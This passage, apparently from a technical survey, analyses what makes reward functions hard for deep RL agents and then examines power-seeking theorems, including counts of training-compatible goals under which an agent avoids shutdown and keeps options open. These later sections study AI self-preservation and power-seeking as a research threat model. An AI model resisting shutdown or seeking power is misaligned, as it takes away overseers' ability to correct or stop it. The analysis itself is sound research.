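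The orbit contains 184,756 rewards. Only 20 of them consist of two blocks, and only 2 alternate perfectly. The average reward changes sign about 10.5 times around the ring, so a reward drawn at random from the orbit is usually much rougher than the block reward.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

Properties other than frequency can also make a reward difficult, and one of them predicts success well on common benchmarks. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, collected 155 deterministic problems: 67 Atari games, 55 ProcGen levels and 33 small MiniGrid gridworlds. They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and listed every state and transition, up to tens of millions of states, so they could compute exact values.

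Their measure comes from a simple algorithm that builds a plan one action at a time:

1. List every possible sequence of $k$ actions from the current state.
2. Play each sequence $m$ times, and act at random for the rest of each episode.
3. Average the total reward for each sequence, and fix the first action of the best one.
4. Move to the next time step and repeat.

With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, the algorithm plays $A^km$ episodes for each of the $T$ actions it has to fix. That takes $T^2A^km$ steps, or $T^2A^H$ with

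$$H=k+\log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, suppose a problem has 4 actions and lasts 50 steps, and the algorithm needs $k=1$ and $m=64$. The effective horizon is then 4, and the algorithm takes 640,000 steps in total. In the worst case, an agent would have to try nearly all the action sequences, which would take more than $10^{31}$ steps.

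If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, the effective horizon is short. Delaying all these rewards until the end of the episode does not lengthen it, because the random play in step 2 continues to the end.

In 104 of the 155 problems, always taking the action with the highest value under the random policy is optimal. This greedy rule is optimal in 80 of the 95 problems where PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO did not.

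Across the problems that PPO solved, the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74. The two algorithms' step counts correlated at 0.77, so the effective horizon predicts each algorithm's step count about as well as the other algorithm's step count does. A prediction based on the number of states had a correlation of only 0.26 for PPO.

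These problems are deterministic, so an agent can solve each one by memorizing a list of actions, without generalizing between states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues removed this shortcut in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) by adding a 25% chance at each step that the environment repeats the previous action. In more than half of the altered problems, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best return.

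A fixed plan no longer works in these problems, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict the random policy's returns and then improved the estimates by looking a few steps ahead. Their algorithm, SQIRL, explores only at random. It solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The networks must have fitted the required values well enough in the problems SQIRL solved, so high frequencies were probably not a serious obstacle there.

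The stochastic version of the effective horizon is

$$\bar H=k+\log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the smallest difference, over all states, between the estimated values of the best and next-best actions after looking $k$ steps ahead. A smaller difference takes more samples to detect.

On the ring, acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal for both rewards, so $k=1$ is enough. The smallest difference is about 0.35 for the block reward and 1.4 for the alternating one. By this formula the block reward needs about 16 times as many samples, although spectral bias predicts that it should be easier to learn. In the middle of the −1 block, the agent has to work out from noisy returns which end is nearer, whereas with the alternating reward every neighbouring state differs sharply from the current one. The effective horizon measures how far ahead an agent must look and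 how precisely it must estimate values, but not how quickly those values vary across a network's inputs. Laidlaw and colleagues note that it leaves out generalization between similar states.

### Telling the sources of difficulty apart

Theorists who study agents with tables separate the difficulty of visiting the states from the difficulty of estimating which action is best. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, add the difficulty of learning a representation of the observations. They measure the effort of visiting states by the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. For estimation they use the suboptimality gaps,

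$$\Delta(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a),$$

and add up $1/\Delta(s,a)$ over all actions that are worse than the best one. Many small gaps give a large sum.

The ring has a diameter of 10 under both rewards, since the reward does not affect how the agent moves. The sum is 12.5 for the block reward and 16.7 for the alternating one, a fairly small difference. By these measures, the two tasks are about equally hard for a tabular agent, and most of the difference in difficulty appears only when a network has to represent the values.

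Conserva and colleagues tested this kind of effect by keeping a problem's states, actions and rewards the same and changing what the agent observed, for example from a short list of numbers to an image. They report that DQN's performance often depended more on the form of the observations than on the problem's tabular difficulty. So whether deep reinforcement learning can realize a reward function depends on the environment, the observations and the network as well as on the reward function itself.

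Researchers need further tests to find out why a run failed. If the agent never reaches a reward, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, every target is zero and even a perfectly flexible network has nothing to learn. Researchers can rule this out by giving the agent data from across the state space. If the agent still fails, they can train the network directly on the correct values. A network that cannot fit these within the usual number of training steps has a fitting problem, as the plain networks did in the toy problem of Yang and colleagues and in Li and Pathak's lava gridworld. If the network does fit them, the difficulty is in estimating the values, because of a long horizon, small gaps or the noise and feedback in TD targets.

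The sources of difficulty can also occur together. A long horizon makes random exploration less likely to reach a distant reward, and a discount factor near 1 can make a value function more intricate, as in the binary-shift problem. A comparison of two games with different horizons therefore provides little evidence about spectral bias. Experiments that change only the reward are more useful.

### One environment, many rewards

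Some rewards are faster to learn from than others for reasons unrelated to neural networks. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) used tabular Q-learning to compare rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour. Agents learned faster with a penalty for each step than with a reward only at the goal. A likely reason is that a step penalty makes the actions an agent has tried look worse than the untried ones, which drives it to explore. With a goal reward, all estimates stay at their initial values until the agent happens to reach the goal. Sowerby also found that a reward in every state helps only if the designer chooses it carefully. Tabular Q-learning has no bias toward smooth functions, so a similar difference between two deep agents would be weak evidence of spectral bias.

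Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan made 77 versions of their 33 MiniGrid problems by reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy. They used the effective horizon to predict how shaping would change the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, well below the correlations across different problems. For PPO, the predictions were also off by a median factor of 2.4, while assuming no change was off by a median factor of only 1.3. Something other than the effective horizon therefore accounts for much of the effect of a reward within one environment. Candidates include the smoothness of the shaped values and differences between the algorithms' exploration and the random exploration that the effective horizon assumes.

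Random rewards would be a more demanding test, because nobody has designed them to be learnable. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) trained simulated robots to perform many distinguishable behaviours. A decoder network predicted which behaviour the agent was attempting, and the agent received more reward when the decoder succeeded. The researchers also tried replacing the decoder with random reward functions for comparison, but gave up after "substantial difficulties in optimizing with random rewards." This fits the idea that ordinary training cannot optimize many rewards, but it is weak evidence about why. The decoder learns along with the agent, so its reward adapts to what the agent can already do, while a random reward may favour states that the agent never finds.

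How researchers generate random rewards also matters. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) mentions earlier work that used randomly initialized neural networks as reward functions. *Neural Redshift* found that random ReLU networks compute mostly low-frequency functions, so if the reward networks were random ReLU networks, their rewards would be smooth in the observations. Shuffling the reward values among the states usually produces much rougher functions. An agent could therefore do well on thousands of rewards from random networks and still fail on most members of an orbit.

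Benchmark rewards are an even less representative sample. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes how the designers of a robot manipulation benchmark rewrote its 50 reward functions. They required, among other things, that PPO be able to reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps. They also found that rewards ranging from about 0.1 to 10 worked significantly better than rewards of at most 1 per step. PPO's success on such tasks partly reflects how the designers chose the rewards, so benchmark success rates probably overstate the share of possible rewards that deep reinforcement learning can realize.

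A direct test of spectral bias would permute one set of reward values in a fixed environment, as on the ring, keeping the network and observations the same. The agent would train on data from all states to rule out failures of exploration. A tabular agent would show which permutations are hard to estimate even without a network. If smoothness matters, the network should do worse than the tabular agent mainly on permutations whose optimal action depends on high frequencies.

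### One representation for many rewards

Researchers have also studied how many rewards a single set of features can serve. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns features of an environment without any reward, then receives a reward and has to act on it with little or no further training. An early version built value functions from the patterns that vary most slowly along transitions, which Mahadevan called proto-value functions.

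Successor features extend the idea. Let $\varphi(s)$ be a list of $d$ features of state $s$, and let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of the future features under policy $\pi$. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=\varphi(s)^\top w$, its Q-function is the same weighted sum of the successor features:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

An agent that has $\psi^\pi$ can therefore evaluate the policy on a new reward by changing only the weights. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this works for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. To improve on its stored policies, the agent can compute each policy's action values for the new reward and take the action with the highest value under any of them.

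Most rewards are not in the span, so the agent has to approximate them. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, do this by linear regression of the reward on the features:

$$z=\left(\mathbb E[\varphi\varphi^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb E[\varphi\,r],\qquad \hat r(s)=\varphi(s)^\top z.$$

The averages are over the states in the training data. The function $\hat r$ is the projection of the reward onto the span, which is the closest approximation that the features allow. The agent uses a policy it has already trained for $\hat r$. If the features are waves on the ring, each weight measures how much of the corresponding wave the reward contains, and the projection drops all waves that are not among the features.

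The table below shows the percentage of the ring's total squared reward that remains when the agent keeps only the slowest waves. The last column is the average over the whole orbit.

| Features | Highest frequency kept | Block reward | Alternating reward | Average of the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 cycle | 82% | 0% | 11% |
| 7 | 3 cycles | 91% | 0% | 32% |
| 11 | 5 cycles | 95% | 0% | 53% |
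| 19 | 9 cycles | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 20 | 10 cycles | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three features, the projected block reward is a single wave that peaks between states 4 and 5. The best policy for this wave is to walk toward the peak, which is also optimal for the original reward, so the agent loses no return even though the projection drops 18% of the reward. With the alternating reward, the projection is zero in every state unless the agent has all 20 features, so an agent with fewer features has no reason to prefer one action over another.

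A general bound follows from an argument in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). If $\hat r$ differs from $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the discounted return of any policy changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may overrate its own policy by this much and underrate the best policy by as much again, so its total loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

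The bound can be very loose. With the block reward and three features, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 and the bound is 16, but the true loss is zero because the best actions stay the same.

### Why the features are mostly slow

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* how several kinds of features come from decomposing a description of the environment's transitions into its main components. Laplacian features are the eigenvectors of a symmetrized transition matrix with the largest eigenvalues, and they vary slowly along transitions. Successor features come from the matrix of long-run visits, $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$. Gao and colleagues prefer to decompose the one-step transition probabilities for each state and action, because these do not depend on a policy. If the features represent these probabilities exactly and their span contains the reward,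 it also contains the Q-function of every policy.

The calculation is especially simple when the features are eigenvectors. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) notes that the reward and the Q-function are then weighted sums of the same features, with weights that differ only by a fixed factor for each feature. The agent learns the reward's weights by regression and multiplies them by these factors to get the Q-function's weights, much as the random walk on the ring amplified slow waves in the reward more than fast ones.

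This amplification is a good reason to keep the slow patterns when memory is limited. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the features that give the highest average return for three kinds of random reward: independent random values in every state, a single random goal, and a few scattered rewards of random size. The same features are best for all three. In deterministic environments, they capture low-frequency information about the reward as the discount factor approaches 1, and high-frequency information as it approaches 0. A far-sighted agent gains more from knowing which region is good than from knowing exactly which state is good, even if the reward is pure noise. The result assumes that policies stay close to a reference policy, so it may not hold for an agent whose behaviour changes greatly.

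The features that are best on average can still be useless for a particular reward, such as the alternating reward. The distribution of rewards also affects whether the agent should act on the projected reward. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier proves that this is the best choice if the rewards in different states are independent of one another, because the features then contain no information about the part of the reward that the projection drops, and the best guess for that part is zero. The proof does not apply to rewards with a single goal. On the ring, the sine and cosine of the goal's position are enough to identify it exactly if the agent knows that there is only one goal. Linear projection does not use this knowledge and spreads the goal over half the ring.

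Forward-backward representations learn both the features and the policies. A function $F(s,a,z)$ represents what follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the policy for task $z$, a function $B(s')$ represents each later state $s'$, and their product $F^\top B$ estimates how often the agent will visit $s'$. The agent encodes a new reward as $z=\mathbb E[r(s)B(s)]$ and takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If the fit were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal for every reward. But Touati and colleagues point out that an exact fit in a continuous environment needs infinitely many features, and that with $d$ features the policies are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards.

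In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact representation needs at least one feature for every pair of state and action, or 60 on the ring. With fewer features, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the optimal Q-values. The size of these errors is not very informative by itself, since multiplying a reward by 1,000 also multiplies the errors by 1,000. More importantly, no finite set of features avoids such rewards in a continuous environment, however large the network that computes the features.

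### How much the projection costs on benchmarks

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with successor features built on ten kinds of basic features, on 13 simulated control tasks. Forward-backward representations and Laplacian features did best. With a good set of training data, the forward-backward agents reached 85% of the score of agents that trained on the same data with the task's reward. The missing 15% includes training errors as well as the loss from projection, so projection probably lowers the score only a little on these tasks. People wrote these rewards to produce recognizable behaviour, and such rewards may lie unusually close to the span of slow features.

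The loss is easier to see in tasks that need precision. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, describe how projecting a reward onto the main patterns of the dynamics blurs it over nearby states. To reduce the blurring, they compute the features in stages. The first group locates the reward roughly, and later groups use that result to describe the region in finer detail. This raised performance by 15% relative to the ordinary method on a task where a simulated robot arm reaches for goals. Most other gains were moderate, and they conclude that the limited range of the features was not the main obstacle in the environments they tested.

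Zheng and colleagues found that training problems can matter more than the number of features. In an environment with only three states, the standard forward-backward method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. They attribute this to the representation and the policies depending on each other. Their simpler variant learns the representation for one fixed policy, then improves on that policy once. In the same environment, its errors relative to its own target fell below one in a million. The variant can represent only one round of improvement, but it raised the average score on four simulated quadruped tasks from 246 to 645.

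The variant did much worse on a robot task where the agent has to move a cube to a goal, scoring 3 compared with 30 for HILP, a method that explicitly learns distances to goals. Zheng and colleagues suspect the sparse reward is the problem, since it is nonzero only at the goal. A reward at a single state contains every frequency in equal amounts, so slow features capture little of it. The distance to a goal is much smoother along transitions and can guide the agent from far away. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the shape of the reward.

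*SUAF* (2026) avoids some of the blurring by computing the differences in immediate reward between actions exactly and using its limited number of features only for the delayed consequences. This would solve the alternating reward if the agent collected the reward of the state it enters. The agent could then use immediate rewards alone to choose to stay in even states and move in odd ones, without needing the ten-cycle wave among its features.

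*Spectral Bellman Method* (Nabati, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the features to one task instead of trying to serve every reward. It does this by fitting the targets that the task's reward produces for many value functions. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning also adapts its features to one reward, so the strict limit for $d$ fixed features does not apply to it. A critic trained on the alternating reward can eventually learn the ten-cycle wave, which an agent with 19 fixed slow features can never learn. The projection results are therefore better evidence about which rewards are simple along an environment's transitions than about which ones an ordinary agent will fail to learn. A reward that slow features capture well can still be hard for a network to fit if states that look alike are many steps apart.

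## Theorems that count reward functions, and how a simplicity bias changes the count

Most rearrangements of the block reward on the ring should take a network longer to learn from, but theorems that count reward functions give every arrangement the same weight. In one of the best-known, Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep many later outcomes reachable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the result covers most reward functions under those assumptions, not all. The result also covers only optimal policies, which trained networks rarely have. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality assumption, so their version can apply to networks if the training process is retargetable.

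### Counting in Pac-Man

In their Pac-Man example, the ghost is on the left, and the cherry and the apple are on the right. The six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 form one orbit:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |

The proof uses swaps, so it doesn't need to list the orbit. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns each assignment that favours left into one that favours right, and so does swapping the utilities of death and the apple. Applying each swap to the two assignments at the top of the table gives four different assignments that favour right, so at least twice as many assignments favour right as favour left.

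The general theorem replaces Pac-Man's choice with any process that turns a reward $r$ into behaviour. Let $f(A\mid r)$ be the probability that the resulting agent ends up in a set of outcomes $A$, and let $B$ be another set. The process is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if there are permutations $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$ that meet three conditions:

- Whenever $r$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, each permuted reward $\varphi_i\cdot r$ makes $B$ more likely than $A$.
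- Each permuted reward belongs to the set of rewards under consideration.
- Two different permutations never turn rewards that favour $A$ into the same reward.

Suppose that $N_A$ rewards in an orbit favour $A$ and $N_B$ favour $B$. Each permutation turns the $N_A$ rewards into $N_A$ different rewards that favour $B$, and the results for different permutations do not overlap. Therefore

$$N_B\ge n\,N_A,$$

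and at least $n/(n+1)$ of the rewards that favour either set favour $B$. In Pac-Man $n$ is 2, which gives two thirds. With 500 kinds of fruit on the right, it would be 500 out of 501.

### Rules that ignore what outcomes look like

This proof does not require the agent to choose well. An agent that minimizes utility dies only when death is worth 0, which is the case in two of the six assignments. A Boltzmann agent chooses each outcome with probability proportional to $e^u$, where $u$ is the outcome's utility. It survives with probability 0.007 in two assignments and at least 0.993 in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 survives with probability 1 in two assignments and 0.5 in the other four. An agent that always goes left is not retargetable, since no reward changes its choice.

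Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, as long as $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$. A copy is a part of $B$ that one can obtain from $A$ by relabelling outcomes. $B$ can have more outcomes than $A$ without containing a copy of it. For example, if the ghosts moved at random, going left could still mean certain death, but there might be no policy that goes right and guarantees a particular final screen. The right side would then contain no copy of the left, however many screens it could lead to.

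If a decision rule depends only on expected utilities, swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps the agent's behaviour toward them. A neural network generally lacks this property because its kernel depends on how similar the observations are. On the ring of 20 states, rotating or reflecting the reward leaves all distances unchanged, so the network learns the rotated or reflected policy equally fast. Only 40 of the about $2.4\times10^{18}$ permutations of the states are rotations or reflections. Under any other permutation, the network may take much longer to learn from the new reward.

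A network can still be retargetable, because the theorem requires only $n$ suitable permutations, not all of them. But researchers have to establish retargetability for the particular training process and can't infer it from the number of outcomes.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli try to do this for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room if its reward depends on the screen after 1,000 steps. An agent that could plan perfectly would steer toward the screen with the highest reward. Far more screens require leaving the room than staying in it, since the other rooms look different and contain more items. If $n$ times as many screens require leaving, then in each orbit, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the reward functions that favour one choice over the other favour leaving.

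Real algorithms cannot search all those screens, so for them the paper considers a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end, depending on which of four kinds it is. A permutation reassigns these amounts among the kinds. DQN stays in the first room under every such reward, so permuting the amounts cannot make it leave.

An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would do better. In the first room the player can end up with nothing or with a key, and the further rooms add a sword. Suppose the items have unequal positive values and training still produces an agent that stays. The key must then be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values sends the agent out to get the sword. (An agent that could reliably bring back both would leave under all these rewards.)

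Turner and Tadepalli exclude constant rewards from this argument, remarking that under such rewards inductive bias would produce agents that stay in the first room. When every outcome earns the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce, so the policy stays close to an untrained network's, which may do little more than repeat one action. In this game, the network's bias alone favours neglecting options. The argument assumes that any useful difference in reward will overcome the bias, but this may not be true when training is short.

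Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example, in which almost any algorithm learns to stay put if only the initial state earns a reward. If only the final state of the game earns the reward, most algorithms fail, because the agent has to get through the whole game before it sees any reward. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and point to Go-Explore, which records how to return to places it has discovered. This helps with poor exploration, but not with a network that is slow to fit the required policy.

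The count also depends on which rewards are permuted. Suppose the player has five possible actions and will die unless it starts by climbing down the ladder. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose a different action, and die, under four fifths of the permutations of those rewards. An agent whose reward depends on the final screen will usually climb down, because most screens require it to be alive. Early in TD learning, a critic's estimates are close to the immediate rewards, so a count over actions may describe the agent better at that stage than a count over final outcomes. In that case, the tendency to keep options open would appear only after the critic had learned about later consequences.

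### Options that the network cannot use

Pac-Man's advantage from going right depends on being able to choose the better fruit. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the cherry branch from the apple branch and always ends up at the apple. Going right is then better only when the apple is worth more than death, which happens in three of the six assignments. If the network instead picks a branch at random, going right is worth the average of the two fruits, which is 7.5 when death is worth 0, 5 when death is worth 5, and 2.5 when death is worth 10. Going right is then better than going left in two assignments, worse in two and equal in two.

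The same calculation for other sets of utilities gives different results. The table assumes that the agent knows what it will earn in each direction:

| Utilities | Picks the better fruit | Always gets the apple | Picks a fruit at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 4 right, 2 left | 3 right, 3 left | 2 right, 2 left, 2 ties |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 right, 1 left | 1 right, 1 left, 1 tie | 2 right, 1 left |
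| 1, 1, 0 | 1 right, 2 ties | 1 right, 1 left, 1 tie | 1 right, 2 left |

If only one outcome is good, an agent that picks at random still usually prefers to survive, because surviving gives it some chance of reaching the good fruit. If only one outcome is bad, it usually prefers death, because in two of the three assignments death is certain to be good, while going right risks the bad fruit. Adding more kinds of fruit increases the share of assignments in which it prefers death. With 500 kinds of fruit and one bad outcome among the 501, death is better in 500 assignments, but only by 0.002, a difference that a noisy critic might not detect.

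If an agent can deliberately reach only $k$ of the outcomes on the right and never ends up at the others, survival is best in $k/(k+1)$ of the assignments with distinct utilities. If an agent has 500 kinds of fruit in front of it but can aim for only three, the assignments where survival is best outnumber the rest by 3 to 1, not 500 to 1.

The formal definition of power also presupposes an agent that can use its options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that the 2021 theorems treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state is

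$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E\left[V^*(s)-R(s)\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal value function and the average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose a state leads to $k$ others, the agent can stay in any of them forever, and their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The optimal agent goes to the best one, so the power of the first state is the average maximum of $k$ such numbers, or $k/(k+1)$. This is 0.5 for one option, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. An agent that picks at random gets 0.5 on average however many options it has, so extra options don't help it even though they increase the state's power.

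### Habits that keep options open by accident

A simplicity bias can also make an agent more likely to keep its options open. Suppose fruit was always on the right during training, and the network learned to move right everywhere, as the CoinRun agents did. At the junction with the ghost on the left, it goes right under all six assignments, while an optimal agent goes right only under the four in which death is not the best outcome.

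Formally, this agent is retargetable from death to fruit, because no reward makes death more likely and so the first condition holds vacuously. But the number of fruits does not affect its behaviour. If the ghost and the fruit swap positions, the same habit leads to death under all six assignments.

A bias toward simple policies therefore helps an agent keep its options open only where the safe action is also a simple one. An agent with a simple policy will usually survive a game in which it would have to take a deliberate detour to die. If it has to dodge moving ghosts to survive, it needs a policy that reacts to small differences between observations.

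### Rewards built from features

The way people specify rewards can also limit the count. They normally reward events, such as eating a dot in Pac-Man or scoring in football, rather than choosing a separate reward for every state. Turner has pointed out that most permutations of such rewards are implausibly complex, since they give one state a high reward and a similar state a low one with no simple rule behind the difference. Under the theorem's second condition, a permuted reward counts only if the designers might specify it.

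Turner analyses this problem by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features and permuting the weights instead of the rewards of individual states. In a small gridworld, an agent can go left, where there is a blank square and a triangle, or right, where there is a blank square, a circle and a star. It can stay forever on any of these squares. If every square has its own reward, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the permutations favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, the guarantee rises to two thirds, because two of the three shapes are on the right.

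Whether the tendency survives depends on the coordinates. If going up leads only to the point $(0,1)$, while going right leads to $(1,0)$ and beyond, swapping the weights of the two coordinates turns every reward that favours up into one that favours right. The theorem then guarantees that at least half of the orderings of any given weights favour right. It doesn't apply if going left leads to $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and going right leads to $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, because no permutation of the weights turns the left branch into a copy of the right one. The agent goes right if both weights are positive and left if both are negative, whichever order the weights are in.

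Coarse features can also weaken a strong tendency. If 1,000 outcomes require survival and one involves death, reward functions that reward each outcome separately favour survival by 1,000 to 1. A reward function that depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead has two weights to permute, so the ratio falls to 1 to 1.

The weights that designers would plausibly choose matter as much as the features. Suppose an agent in the strategy game *StarCraft II* is rewarded with a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If some resource has a positive weight, a capable learning process should produce an agent that gathers it and so avoids losing early. If all the weights are negative, the agent should learn to throw its resources away. If they are all zero, training does nothing, and a random policy soon loses to any reasonable opponent. Designers who want an agent to play well will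 probably choose positive weights, so a realistic set of rewards may favour keeping options open more than a set in which positive and negative weights count equally.

The designers' features limit which rewards they can specify, and the distinctions the network has learned further limit which of those rewards can change its behaviour. A designer could give cherries and apples different values, but if the network doesn't distinguish between them, the difference has no effect on where the agent goes.

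### A prior that favours short rewards

A short argument, also from Turner, shows that a preference for simple rewards cannot completely rule out the rewards that favour keeping options, even if most of them are complicated. The argument uses a simplicity prior, which gives each reward $r$ a weight of $2^{-K(r)}$, where $K(r)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $r$. Let $\varphi$ be a permutation that turns every option-neglecting reward, such as one that makes death best for Pac-Man, into an option-preserving one.

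A program for the permuted reward can run the program for $r$ and then apply $\varphi$. With $c$ bits to connect the two parts, this gives

$$K(\varphi\cdot r)\le K(r)+K(\varphi)+c.$$

The permuted reward therefore has at least $2^{-(K(\varphi)+c)}$ times the weight of the original. Different rewards remain different after the permutation, so we can add up the weights without counting any of them twice:

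$$P(\text{preserving})\ge2^{-(K(\varphi)+c)}\,P(\text{neglecting}).$$

This bound can be very weak. If every reward falls into one of the two groups and the permutation takes 5 bits in total to describe, option-preserving rewards have at least 3% of the weight. At 10 bits the minimum is about 0.1%, and at 20 bits it is about one in a million. A program could find a suitable permutation by searching through all of them, but it would need a description of the environment, which adds to the total number of bits. The bound therefore gets weaker as the environment gets more complex. It also depends on the programming language, because some languages could give option-neglecting rewards especially short programs.

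The true share is probably larger, since many permutations can contribute. Suppose $n$ outcomes require survival, and swapping death with any one of them makes survival best. Naming one of $n$ outcomes takes about $\log_2n$ bits, so each swap contributes about $2^{-c}/n$ times the weight of the option-neglecting rewards. Together the $n$ swaps contribute about $2^{-c}$ times that weight, regardless of $n$. The prior has cancelled the advantage of having more outcomes, so this argument guarantees only a constant ratio, whereas a uniform count guarantees at least $n$ to 1. In the experiments with random networks, the growing number of complex functions similarly cancelled their lower probability.

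The argument concerns short descriptions of rewards, so it does not transfer directly to a network's bias. A few lines of code can rearrange the block reward on the ring into the alternating reward, but a network should take much longer to learn the alternating reward than the block reward. An option-preserving reward may therefore have substantial weight under a simplicity prior without producing an option-preserving agent.

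### Goals that are compatible with training

The permutations so far have changed the training reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, keep it fixed and ask what the agent might do in a new situation. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training is optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

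Suppose the agent later enters a state from which it can reach only states it never visited during training, and one of its actions there shuts it down. Rewards in the unvisited states don't affect the agent's behavior in training, so permuting them in a compatible goal always gives another compatible goal.

Krakovna and Kramar then compare shutdown with a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. Let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits to that state. If the state's reward is $r_1$ and the reward for shutdown is $r_0$, shutdown can be optimal only if

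$$r_0\ge r_1V.$$

If $V$ is greater than 1 and rewards are not negative, $r_0$ must then be larger than $r_1$. Swapping the two rewards makes repeated visits worth $r_0V$ and shutdown worth $r_1$, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

The discount factor determines which states qualify. If the agent needs 10 steps to reach a state and another 10 for each return visit, $V$ is about 0.6 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 1.6 at $\gamma=0.95$, so the state qualifies only at the higher discount factor. With $n$ qualifying states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

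Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. A network with a simplicity bias would violate that assumption. A uniform choice would give new states rewards unrelated to anything the agent had learned, but the CoinRun agents extended a familiar pattern and ran to the end of the level. A network may well choose the shutdown state if it resembles states that earned high reward in training. The network may avoid shutdown, even if there is only one alternative, if the shutdown state resembles states in which the agent died.

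Trained agents may still resist shutdown, because many simple goals are easier to achieve while the agent is running. But the probability that they resist would then depend on which goals the network tends to learn, and $n/(n+1)$ would not estimate it. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. If every state carries a penalty, the agent receives that penalty again on each visit, so shutdown can easily become the best choice.

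### From counts to predictions

In a philosophical critique of these theorems as predictions, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that they make almost no assumptions about the people who design AI systems. An agent with a particular reward has no reason to care what it would do under a permuted one. The count is informative only if designers or environments could easily have produced the permuted rewards, and Thorstad thinks this needs a separate argument. Similarly, most permutations of moral values would favour harming an old lady over helping her, but this gives little reason to expect a fairly decent person to harm her.

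Turner and Tadepalli concede part of this. They state that their results do not prove that people will build dangerous power-seeking agents, and they set aside agents whose goals match human interests and agents that are not retargetable. The analysis of features and the simplicity prior both make the set of rewards more realistic, but neither describes the rewards that designers choose. Even knowing those rewards would not be enough to tell whether a trained agent seeks power, because a network can learn to do something other than maximize its reward.

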